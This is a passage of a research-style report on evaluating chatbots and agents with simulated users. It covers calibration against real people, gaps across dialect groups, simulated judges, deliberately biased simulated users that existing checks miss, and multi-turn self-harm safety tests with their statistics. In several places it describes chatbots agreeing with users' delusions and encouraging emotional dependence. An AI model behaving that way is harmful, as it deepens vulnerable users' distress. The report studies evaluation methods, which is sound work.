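The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each attempted four of 18 shop tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, with three tasks at each level. A task's level depended on how many of five runs had succeeded when GPT-4o played both agent and customer.

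The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with people in the United States, close to its 50% average in simulation, which follows from the tasks' even spread of difficulty. The gap was small because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with 60% success in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

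To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error. If h is the success rate with people at one level of difficulty, s the rate in simulation and w that level's share of the human conversations, then

calibration error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

For people in the United States it was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error comes from how the team chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Because no success rate can be below zero, any error at that level must be an underestimate. The result for moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

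When the team told the simulated user to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 changed difficulty level. Seshadri and colleagues see this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but chance could produce much the same result. A task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four if someone repeated the five runs.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty, the agent's average success across all the simulated users. They also found that one group of people differed from another by 8.1 points. GPT-4o's calibration error was only slightly larger, at 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1's was 17.2. The agent's success with GPT-4o as the user was therefore fairly close to its success with people at each level of difficulty, even though GPT-4o's communication style scored just 31.5 out of 100. However, errors on individual tasks can cancel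 out within a level.

Conversations with simulated users can also fail as often as conversations with people, but for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and the user alone for 40.0%. For the failures with people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would probably spend too much time on how the agent handles clear requests and too little on helping people who misread an option or forget part of what they wanted.

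Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulated users for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons between models, which is reasonable. A developer who changes an agent's instructions can run the same 165 tasks that evening. If the "easy mode" is equally easy for both versions, an improvement will still show in the score, unless the agent is already close to a perfect score. But the developer can't tell customers that the agent will succeed as often with them as with simulated users.

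### Different groups of people

People differ, so simulated users have no single standard to match. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. They recruited about 40 people for nearly every group in the table, which covers ages 18 to 34.

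| Group | Calibration error of the simulated user | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The simulated user matched AAVE speakers and Indian participants least closely. Across all ages in the United States, the calibration error was 20.3 for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent also succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, at 39.4% against 50.6%. The difference remained significant after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 33.4% against 52.1%, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part.

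A common failure was that the agent took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% of simulated ones. A benchmark that used only the simulated user would produce a single rate between those of the two groups and would not reveal the disparity. The study can't show whether dialect itself caused the difference, because race and dialect always went together.

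The differences between countries are less certain. Success rates didn't differ significantly between them, and small samples inflate the calibration error. With 40 people per group, each level of difficulty has about 27 conversations, and even a perfect simulated user would show an error of 4 to 5 points by chance. The true difference between India and young speakers of Standard American English could therefore be much smaller than the measured 5.9 points. The larger difference over all ages in the United States is based on more people.

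Giving the simulated user a typical first name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria didn't reliably help. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. With five runs per task, some of these changes are probably noise too, but they give no reason to think that a name and a city make the simulated user representative of Kenyan customers.

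### Simulated users as judges

Some tests also ask the simulated user to rate the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same survey afterwards. GPT-5.1, which was about average at matching people's ratings, rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than people did on a three-option scale. It also gave the agent higher ratings overall and on willingness to use it again. Its ratings were slightly lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task.

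τ-bench avoids such ratings by checking the database, but that check often disagreed with people too. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. In 33% of those it had marked as successes, they thought that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of this disagreement comes from faults in the tasks that later audits uncovered. It is also natural, since a customer can't see the database. An agent that quietly changes the wrong order may leave its customer satisfied, and one that correctly refuses a refund may not. The database check is the better guide to whether the agent followed the shop's rules, and only people can report whether they would want to use it again.

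### Whether simulated users rank models as people would

In both τ-bench studies, people talked to only one agent, so neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly. SimulatorArena comes closer to showing this, because Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. Of these conversations, 450 were about a mathematics problem and 459 were about writing an email, a story or a blog post. Participants chose a problem or topic that interested them, which makes their questions more natural than those of someone playing a role. Conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average, and afterwards each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

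GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the assistants, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated them. Dou and colleagues grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups for each kind of task. They calculated the rank correlation between the groups' average human ratings and their average simulated ratings.

With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. The team then gave the simulated user a profile of a real participant, which GPT-4o had written from that person's conversation. The profile could include what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they behaved, such as whether they asked for explanations. The best profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

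For tutoring, the best profile described only how the student behaved in conversation. It also cut the average message to 23.5 words, much closer to the real students' 15.5. For documents, where users bring more of their own ideas, the full profile worked best. Imitating a person's spelling and grammar had little effect by itself, so a simulated user can probably write in tidy sentences as long as it asks and answers questions as a person would.

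These correlations are encouraging, but the 0.77 doesn't measure how accurately the simulated user ranks the nine assistants. If every assistant gets lower ratings on harder problems, a simulated user that notices the difficulty will give ratings that correlate well with people's across the 27 groups, even if it can't tell the assistants apart. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones from the Phi-3 family, which are easy to detect. When the team later tested 18 assistants, the simulated user rated the interaction between 8.82 and 9.10 for 17 of them. Its ratings of the finished documents varied more and are probably the better guide.

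The profiles may also reflect the original assistant's quality, because each describes how a person behaved with that particular assistant. A profile might describe a student whose tutor explained badly as someone who struggles and complains, and the simulated student would then struggle and complain too. Some of the improvement could come from this information, which would not help in judging a new assistant.

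People disagree too much for any simulated user to match individual ratings closely. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. For two people with the same mathematics problem and assistant, the figure was 55.9%. A simulated user can at best predict the average of many people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) later reported higher correlations with these same human ratings for trained simulators than for prompted ones at every model size it compared, which suggests that training can improve on prompting.

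*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Arena, tests ranking more directly. The team took 351 real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as websites and games, and had six simulated users take the people's place with nine agents. To get a reference ranking, the team used a language model to label how other real users had reacted to the same agents in about 1,000 sessions per agent.

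The simulated user from SimulatorArena ranked the agents most accurately, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the reference ranking. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so with nine agents and no ties, it had 30 of the 36 pairs right. A simulated user that the team built on Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 26 pairs, but it scored higher on resembling people as a group (87 against 79) and on staying true to the individual user it replaced (83 against 74). The most human-like simulated user was therefore not the best at ranking, although a difference of four pairs is small.

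Faithfulness to an individual user is also hard to define once the agent changes. In one session, the real user wanted a video channel and chose alternate history as its topic. The simulated user chose strange events on the internet, which the team's judge marked as a major departure from the goal. But the real user had picked the topic from an agent's suggestions, and the simulated user may have been offered different ones, so the different choice doesn't necessarily mean a different goal.

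### A simulated user with a favourite

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing measures of simulated users fall when something goes wrong, by damaging a simulated user on purpose. For each real session, they ran one conversation with a normal simulated user and another with an altered one, using the same agent and opening request. They repeated this with ten alterations and counted one as detected if at least one score in a set of measures reliably fell.

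The table shows the results for three sets of measures, from SimulatorArena, VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users), and SWE-Together (the coding test that attaches conditions to recorded messages).

| What the altered user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | Detected | Detected | Detected |
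| Approves broken work | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| States every requirement at the start | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Forgets the requirements | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Writes in a different style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Switches to another language | Detected | Detected | Missed |
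| Finds and fixes the agent's errors | Detected | Detected | Detected |

The fourth set, from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none of the ten. However, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested only its measures of behaviour, not its comparisons of success rates and ratings.

Detecting a flaw in a simulated user may be of little use. SimulatorArena's measures detected the simulated user who approves broken work only because its writing style became slightly less like the real person's. The interaction rating rose by about one point out of ten, so an evaluator who selected simulated conversations by that rating would prefer the ones in which the user accepted broken work.

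The simulated user that favours one agent is the most worrying case for anyone comparing models. The team told this user to excuse that agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback, while keeping the real user's goal, requirements and style. In the earlier formula, this raises b for the favoured agent only.

Most of the measures compare the simulated user's messages with a profile or with the real person's messages. A simulated user that favours one agent, praising it for work it would criticise from another, passes these checks because it still asks for the right thing in the right style. VISTA's three consistency scores hardly moved. Some scores improved, since a pleased user shows less frustration, and a language model used to distinguish simulated users from real ones flagged the biased user less often than the normal one. Measures of a whole population's behaviour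 also miss the bias, because only the conversations with one agent change and warm feedback is normal in itself.

Only a comparison between agents can show this, and SimulatorArena includes one. With the favouritism, the agreement between its ratings and the reference ranking fell by 0.03, but the margin of error included zero. For the team's own measure, which counts how often the user approves or objects, the drop was 0.04, and the margin of error didn't include zero. So one measure detected the favouritism and the other missed it, although the two drops differed by only 0.01. A single number for the whole ranking is too coarse here. With nine agents, swapping two neighbours changes Kendall's correlation by only 0.056, although that swap may decide which agent a company buys.

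The new measures detected all ten alterations, but the same team chose the alterations and designed the measures, so this is weak evidence that the measures would detect an unexpected fault. When favouritism was mild, with only a tenth of the favoured agent's conversations altered, the ranking measure was hardly better than guessing at distinguishing affected sets of conversations from unaffected ones. It became reliable only when most or all of that agent's conversations were altered.

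Reading the transcripts doesn't solve the problem either. People who saw a normal and an altered conversation side by side identified the altered one 53% of the time for favouritism and 56% overall, when guessing would give 50%.

Favouritism can also appear without any instruction. In one unaltered pair of conversations, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so the weaker agent benefited from a user who didn't check the work. Comparing the simulated user's reactions to different agents on work that people have judged equally good would test for this kind of bias more directly.

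### What evidence a claim needs

How much checking a simulated user needs depends on what the evaluator wants to say with the results.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The new version does better than the old one with this simulated user | Repeated runs with the same simulated user |
| People will do better with model A than with model B | People using both models on a sample of the tasks |
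| The model completes 75% of customers' requests | Results with people like those customers, making requests like theirs |
| The model works equally well for two groups of people | Results with people from both groups |
| People like using the model | Ratings from people who have used it |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing models by testing widely with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the models rank in the same order with people as with simulated users. Anyone who uses human conversations to improve the simulated user should check it against different people and tasks.

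The smaller set still has to be large enough to distinguish the models. If people succeed 60% of the time with one model and 50% with another, 50 conversations per model would give a standard error of about 10 points for the difference, as large as the difference itself. An evaluator would need roughly 385 conversations per model for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and more if each person takes part several times. An evaluator can therefore use a small human check to detect a simulated user that is badly wrong, but not to confirm the ranking of two similar models.

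Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulated users, which is cheaper. If a result changes when another language model plays the customer, the evaluator knows not to trust it. Agreement between simulated users is less informative, because language models share many habits. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, most general-purpose simulated users made the agent look better than it did with people, so averaging their results would also have overstated its performance.

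## Safety tests of long conversations

Some of the harm a chatbot can do builds up over many replies, none of which looks alarming by itself. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who believes his neighbours are spying on him. The chatbot treats the belief as reasonable, so he feels understood and shares more elaborate theories. The chatbot keeps agreeing, and he becomes more certain. In another example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for reassurance about contamination, and the relief the answer brings makes them more likely to ask again.

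The source of the user's messages matters a great deal in these tests because the harm comes from how the user and the chatbot affect each other. Suppose that in a recorded conversation, a model agreed with the user's suspicions about his neighbours, and the user then thanked it for believing him and said he would confront them. If the target model instead gently asks what else might explain the noises, user-turn replay still sends the message thanking it and announcing the confrontation. A real user might have calmed down and mentioned that he hadn't slept for days. Or he might have accused the model of taking the neighbours' side, which would be a different kind of hard test.

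Replay can overstate the danger of conversations with a good model, but it can also understate the danger of conversations with a bad one. If the source model was careful and the target model agrees with everything, the recorded user stays as doubtful as he was in the original conversation, whereas a real user might have become more convinced.

### Starting from another model's mistakes

OpenAI began with prefix tests, in which a new model writes the next reply in a recorded conversation and a grader checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's policies. In October 2025, it added two sets of these conversations to its safety tests, one about unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one about mental health, which covers signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A month later, the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described OpenAI's offline tests, which involve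 no live users, as typically "very long conversations seeded with undesired behavior from past models".

This tests whether a model can recover from a bad history. It doesn't test whether the model would have created one. Let h be the chance that a model lets a long conversation turn harmful, and r the chance that it then puts things right. If conversations that never turn harmful also end well,

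share of conversations that end badly = h × (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of model A's conversations turn harmful and it recovers in half of those, while 10% of model B's turn harmful and it recovers in 80% of those. Model B scores much higher on the seeded test, which measures only the recovery rate r, but 2% of its conversations end badly, compared with 1% of model A's.

It is still useful to test recovery separately. An evaluator would need about 5,000 new conversations with model A to collect 100 that had turned harmful, while a seeded test starts with all 100. The situation also arises in real use when a company replaces the model behind its chatbot and a user returns to an old conversation, which may contain the previous model's mistakes.

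OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which makes comparisons between old and new models harder to interpret. On the mental-health set, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.251 and the October version scored 0.944, where 1 would mean that no reply broke the policies. If many of the cases came from the August model's own failures, its low score was partly a result of how the cases were chosen.

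For GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reported early results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others keep the current one. The table compares these results with the offline scores. The predecessor of GPT-5.1 Instant is the October version of GPT-5 Instant.

| Test | Offline score, predecessor | Offline score, GPT-5.1 | Change with live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 0.944 | 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
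| Mental health, Thinking | 0.466 | 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 0.986 | 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 0.812 | 0.785 | Better, high confidence |

The only high-confidence live result went in the opposite direction from the offline score. This may be because GPT-5.1 Thinking was less likely to encourage dependence, but no better at pulling back after another model had encouraged it. The offline drop of 2.7 points could also be due to chance.

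### Simulated users and a score for every reply

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a second kind of test, for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user, which OpenAI describes as realistic but adversarial, holds a long conversation with the target model and responds to what it says. OpenAI also kept its tests that use recorded conversations.

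The scoring changed at the same time. In the recorded tests, only the final reply counts, while in the simulated conversations the grader checks every reply by the target model. Checking every reply matters for harms that build up. For example, a model might encourage a user's hopelessness for five turns and then end with a helpline number, and it would get full marks if only the last reply were scored.

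OpenAI's wording leaves some doubt about whether the new score is a share of messages or of conversations. The card defines it as the share of the assistant's messages that don't violate policy, but describes the check as "whether any assistant response violates policy", which suggests one result per conversation. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on self-harm. If each conversation has ten replies and bad replies occur independently, only about 39% of conversations would be free of bad replies under the first reading, while fewer than 1% of replies would be bad under the second.

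The self-harm scores for three models were as follows.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversations, last reply | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Simulated users, every reply | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 |

The last column does not show that GPT-5.3 Instant is safer with a responsive user than with a recorded one. The two tests use different conversations, and the recorded ones may start from another model's failures. One test scores the last reply and the other scores the share of good messages, so a model that writes nine good replies and then a bad one gets 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second.

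Changes between models are easier to interpret because each row uses the same method throughout. Both scores fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3, and OpenAI called both drops regressions. The drop with simulated users was only 0.9 points, though, and the card doesn't give the number of conversations.

A later result allows a rough estimate of the test's size. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that emotional-reliance scores with simulated users had fallen from 0.995 to 0.963 between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under a standard test for the difference between two proportions, this implies at most about 150 independent results per model. The test could have included many more replies than that, since replies from one conversation tend to be good or bad together. If the March test was about the same size, a fall of 0.9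 points is almost uninformative.

### What live users add

OpenAI also tried GPT-5.3 Instant with live users before the launch and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It said it would investigate the difference between its offline and online results.

The two results may not conflict. The offline tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and a model can get worse at these without any visible change in ordinary use. A/B tests are also weak at detecting changes in rare events, as OpenAI acknowledged when it reported the GPT-5.1 results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), about 3.6 in every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 Thinking broke the self-harm policy. OpenAI would need about 5.6 million replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% rise from that rate. A test that finds no increase is therefore good evidence against a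 large rise but not against a moderate one.

OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content on the model alone, without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT. This is sensible for finding weaknesses in the model, but it is another reason why a lower score may not mean worse behavior in real use.

GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in both kinds of offline test. The self-harm score rose from 0.953 to 0.987 on recorded conversations and from 0.955 to 0.977 with simulated users. The emotional-reliance score with simulated users rose from 0.953 to 0.985. Using the method it later named Deployment Simulation, OpenAI also forecast from ordinary conversations that bad replies involving emotional reliance would fall from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000.

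In real use, the rate was about three times the forecast and twice the rate in GPT-5.2's system card. Changes in the grading or in who was using the model could explain some of the rise. Even so, three adversarial scores close to 1 and a favourable forecast did not guarantee that fewer users would get replies that encourage dependence.

### When the recorded and simulated tests disagree

In the system cards from March to May 2026, scores on the two self-harm tests always rose or fell together from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores 2.8 points lower than GPT-5.4's on recorded conversations and 4.0 points lower with simulated users. This suggests that the recorded conversations alone would have been enough to tell whether a new model was better or worse.

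OpenAI's August card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, reports different results. It compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which Sol was replacing. The self-harm score barely changed on recorded conversations, from 0.937 to 0.934, but with simulated users it showed a statistically significant drop, from 0.967 to 0.901. OpenAI again saw no increase in undesirable responses with live users and released the model.

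Without simulated users, OpenAI would have had no warning of this change. But the result doesn't show that the test detected it because the simulated users responded to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have led conversations in worse directions than the recorded ones took, or the simulated users may have pushed it harder than they pushed its predecessor. The model may also have made its mistakes in the middle of conversations, where only the new scoring would catch them. OpenAI could easily test the last explanation by grading only the final replies in the simulated conversations. If the fall disappeared, the new scoring would be responsible for it.

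The same scores also show that comparing numbers from different cards is risky. Each cell in this table gives the self-harm score on recorded conversations, then the score with simulated users.

| Model | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.874 / 0.845 | 0.836 / 0.842 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.923 / 0.920 | 0.936 / 0.976 | |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.895 / 0.911 | 0.884 / 0.924 | 0.846 / 0.816 |
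| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 0.878 / 0.913 | 0.844 / 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | | | 0.937 / 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | | | 0.934 / 0.901 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's score with simulated users fell by more than ten points between May and August, a larger drop than the one OpenAI flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally compare only scores within the same table. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 8.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 in the August card, which tests both, but its August score is slightly lower than GPT-5.3's score in the March card.

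OpenAI still used both kinds of test in September 2026. In tests with simulated users, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. A prefix test suits this well because the evaluator can give every model the same scattered signs of intent.

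### Anthropic's tests

Tests of single messages can miss large differences in how models handle longer conversations. When users made clearly risky requests about suicide or self-harm in one message, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 98.7% and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In conversations of several turns, the figures were 86%, 78% and 56%. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 grew from 1.4 points to 30. The longer scenarios may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

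Anthropic doesn't explain how it produces the user's messages in those conversations. In a separate test, Anthropic has Claude continue real conversations to see whether Claude can correct its course partway through. This is a prefix test of recovery, like OpenAI's seeded conversations.

Later Claude models also show that a model can behave differently from the product built on it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to users who talk about suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website, largely fixed the problem. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. New models therefore don't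 always regress more in long conversations than on single requests.

### A scripted test and a reactive one

Outside the companies, two studies from 2026 took opposite approaches to mental-health conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) used scripted users to test whether newer OpenAI models had lost the empathy that many users missed after the company announced it would retire GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, with ten user messages each. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini received identical messages but wrote their own replies, so this is user-turn replay with messages written for the study. Each model went through each script five times, and a language model graded all 2,100 replies on six scales from 1 to 10.

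Empathy scores were almost the same for the three models, between 8.73 and 8.83. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70), and these differences nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Grading every reply showed a larger gap in crisis recognition in a conversation with a minor who self-harms. GPT-4o scored only 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

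Because the user messages were identical, these differences can't be due to an easier or more talkative user. However, Keeman and Keeman treat the 70 conversations with each model as separate pieces of evidence, even though they come from only 14 scripts. The script about panic attacks alone accounts for about a third of the gap in advice safety.

The scripts also have the opposite problem from the recorded user who keeps escalating, because each conversation moves towards a resolution in its last three messages, whatever the model has said. The user recovers in the same way whether or not the model recognised the crisis, so the test can detect a missed crisis but can't show how it would affect the user.

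Weilnhammer and colleagues used reactive users, all simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They created 30 users by combining five conditions, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want from the chatbot, such as approval for a risky decision. Each user held three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A language model rated every turn for concerning behaviour by the chatbot.

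Concern ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply with simulated users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ratings overall and Grok 4 the highest. The nine chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones generally did better, so the ratings are probably out of date. Sonnet's result may also be less reliable because the same model played the user.

The rise over time has two possible causes. Each agreeable reply may have made the chatbots more likely to agree again, or the simulated users may have asked for more as they went along. The simulated users had instructions to probe for weaknesses, so their later messages were probably harder to answer well. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could give a chatbot one of the late messages with a neutral summary of the facts instead of the full conversation. If the reply were just as bad, the cause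 would be the message itself.

The study's stopping rule, by contrast, may have slowed the rise in the average. A simulated user could end the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had broken a rule, so some of the worst conversations contributed no later turns.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also sorted the conversations by how concern changed over time. Concern stayed low in one group, climbed gradually in another, and jumped after the first turn and remained high in a third. In a fourth, it rose and then fell as the chatbot recovered. A test that scored only the last reply could give these conversations the same result as ones in which nothing had gone wrong, even though the user had already read the harmful replies.

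## Repeatability and cost

OpenAI called a 0.9-point drop on one of its self-harm tests a regression, but rerunning the same test can change a score by that much. An evaluator may want to repeat the inputs, the conversation or the conclusion, for example that one model passes more scenarios than another. User-turn replay repeats only the user's messages, while a prefix test also repeats the earlier replies. An interactive test repeats neither, but with enough runs it can still lead to the same conclusion.

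Evaluators often set the tested model's temperature (how randomly it chooses each token) to zero, but this doesn't reliably remove randomness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at 500 programming tasks, with ten runs of each set-up and no simulated user. In one task at temperature zero, two attempts by the same model began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task. Small rounding differences in the computation can cause such a split.

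The gap between the best and worst scores across a set-up's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

### Where the variation comes from

Interactive tests have more sources of variation. Between runs, the simulated user may reword a request, the judge may rate the same reply differently, and a tool such as a web search may return different results. The choice of scenarios also affects scores, because another equally good set might be easier or harder.

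*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, reports how much scores varied across complete runs and across repeated grading by the judge. Three complete runs, each with new conversations, had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the judge graded one fixed set of conversations three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. The judge may cause a good part of the variation between runs. Kimi's scores seemed to vary more across repeated grading than across complete runs, which suggests that three runs are too few to measure this well.

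The true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times an estimate based on three runs. This uncertainty also weakens Seshadri and colleagues' suggestion that results are steadier when the agent and the simulated user are more alike. With GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench, the standard deviation was 1.2 points when GPT-4o also played the customer and 3.3 when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, but three runs with each customer are too few to establish that difference.

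A model's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual scenarios vary. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one model five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index. But 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated personality passed in some runs and failed in others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that, in 42% of the combinations of four long tasks and various agent set-ups, the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

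### The error of an average score

Let pᵢ be the chance that a model passes scenario i in a new run. Let S be the variance of these chances across scenarios, and R the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance between runs of the same scenario. With n scenarios and k runs of each,

variance of the average score = S/n + R/(n × k)

The standard error, the square root of this variance, is how far the score would typically be from the model's true average over all scenarios of this kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the formula by treating the scenarios as a random sample from a much larger set. If each scenario is run once and scored pass or fail, S + R equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate.

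With a simulated user, the model tested on TurnFlow passed 73 of 200 cases, or 36.5%. The pass rate's standard error is √(0.365 × 0.635 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 43%.

More runs reduce only the part of the error that comes from R. The table shows how much this would help if differences between runs caused a third or two thirds of the variance.

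| Runs per scenario | Standard error if runs cause a third of the variance | Standard error if runs cause two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Running 200 scenarios four times each takes 800 conversations. Running 800 different scenarios once each would take the same amount of computing and reduce the standard error to 1.7 points in either case, so adding new scenarios is better if someone can write them.

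The formula also shows a disadvantage of recorded users. With a simulated user, variation in what the user says from run to run is part of R, and averaging over more runs reduces its effect. If the evaluator replays a single recording of the user, this variation disappears and the test looks more repeatable. But another recording of the same scenario might have produced a different score. That uncertainty is now part of S, and replaying the same recording more times does not reduce it.

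Miller similarly warns about lowering the temperature. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. R falls to zero, but S triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

Scenarios that share a user or a source text are not independent, so the simple formula underestimates the standard error. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The same caution applies to AMEMGYM, the memory test, because its 200 questions concern only 20 simulated users.

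### Comparing two models

When two models face the same scenarios, the evaluator should compare them one scenario at a time. If dᵢ is model A's average score on scenario i minus model B's, then

standard error of the difference = √(variance of dᵢ / n)

The paired standard error is usually smaller than the one calculated by treating the two scores as unrelated, because models tend to fail the same scenarios. Suppose model A passes 87 of 200 scenarios and model B passes 73, a difference of 7 percentage points. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. But suppose both models pass 56 of the same scenarios, A alone passes another 31, and B alone passes another 17. The paired standard error is then 3.4 points, and the difference is just large enough to be statistically significant.

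Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a great many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. For two similar models with one run each, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. Differences between runs usually contributed more to the paired error than differences between questions did, so extra runs often help more in comparing two models than in measuring one. This evidence is not specifically about simulated users, but they should, if anything, increase the variation between runs.

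Small differences can still take many runs to confirm. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. They base this on the median standard deviation in their experiments, 1.5 points. With 500 tasks, 36 runs means 18,000 attempts per agent. The result still applies only to those 500 tasks, because the calculation doesn't account for variation from the choice of tasks.

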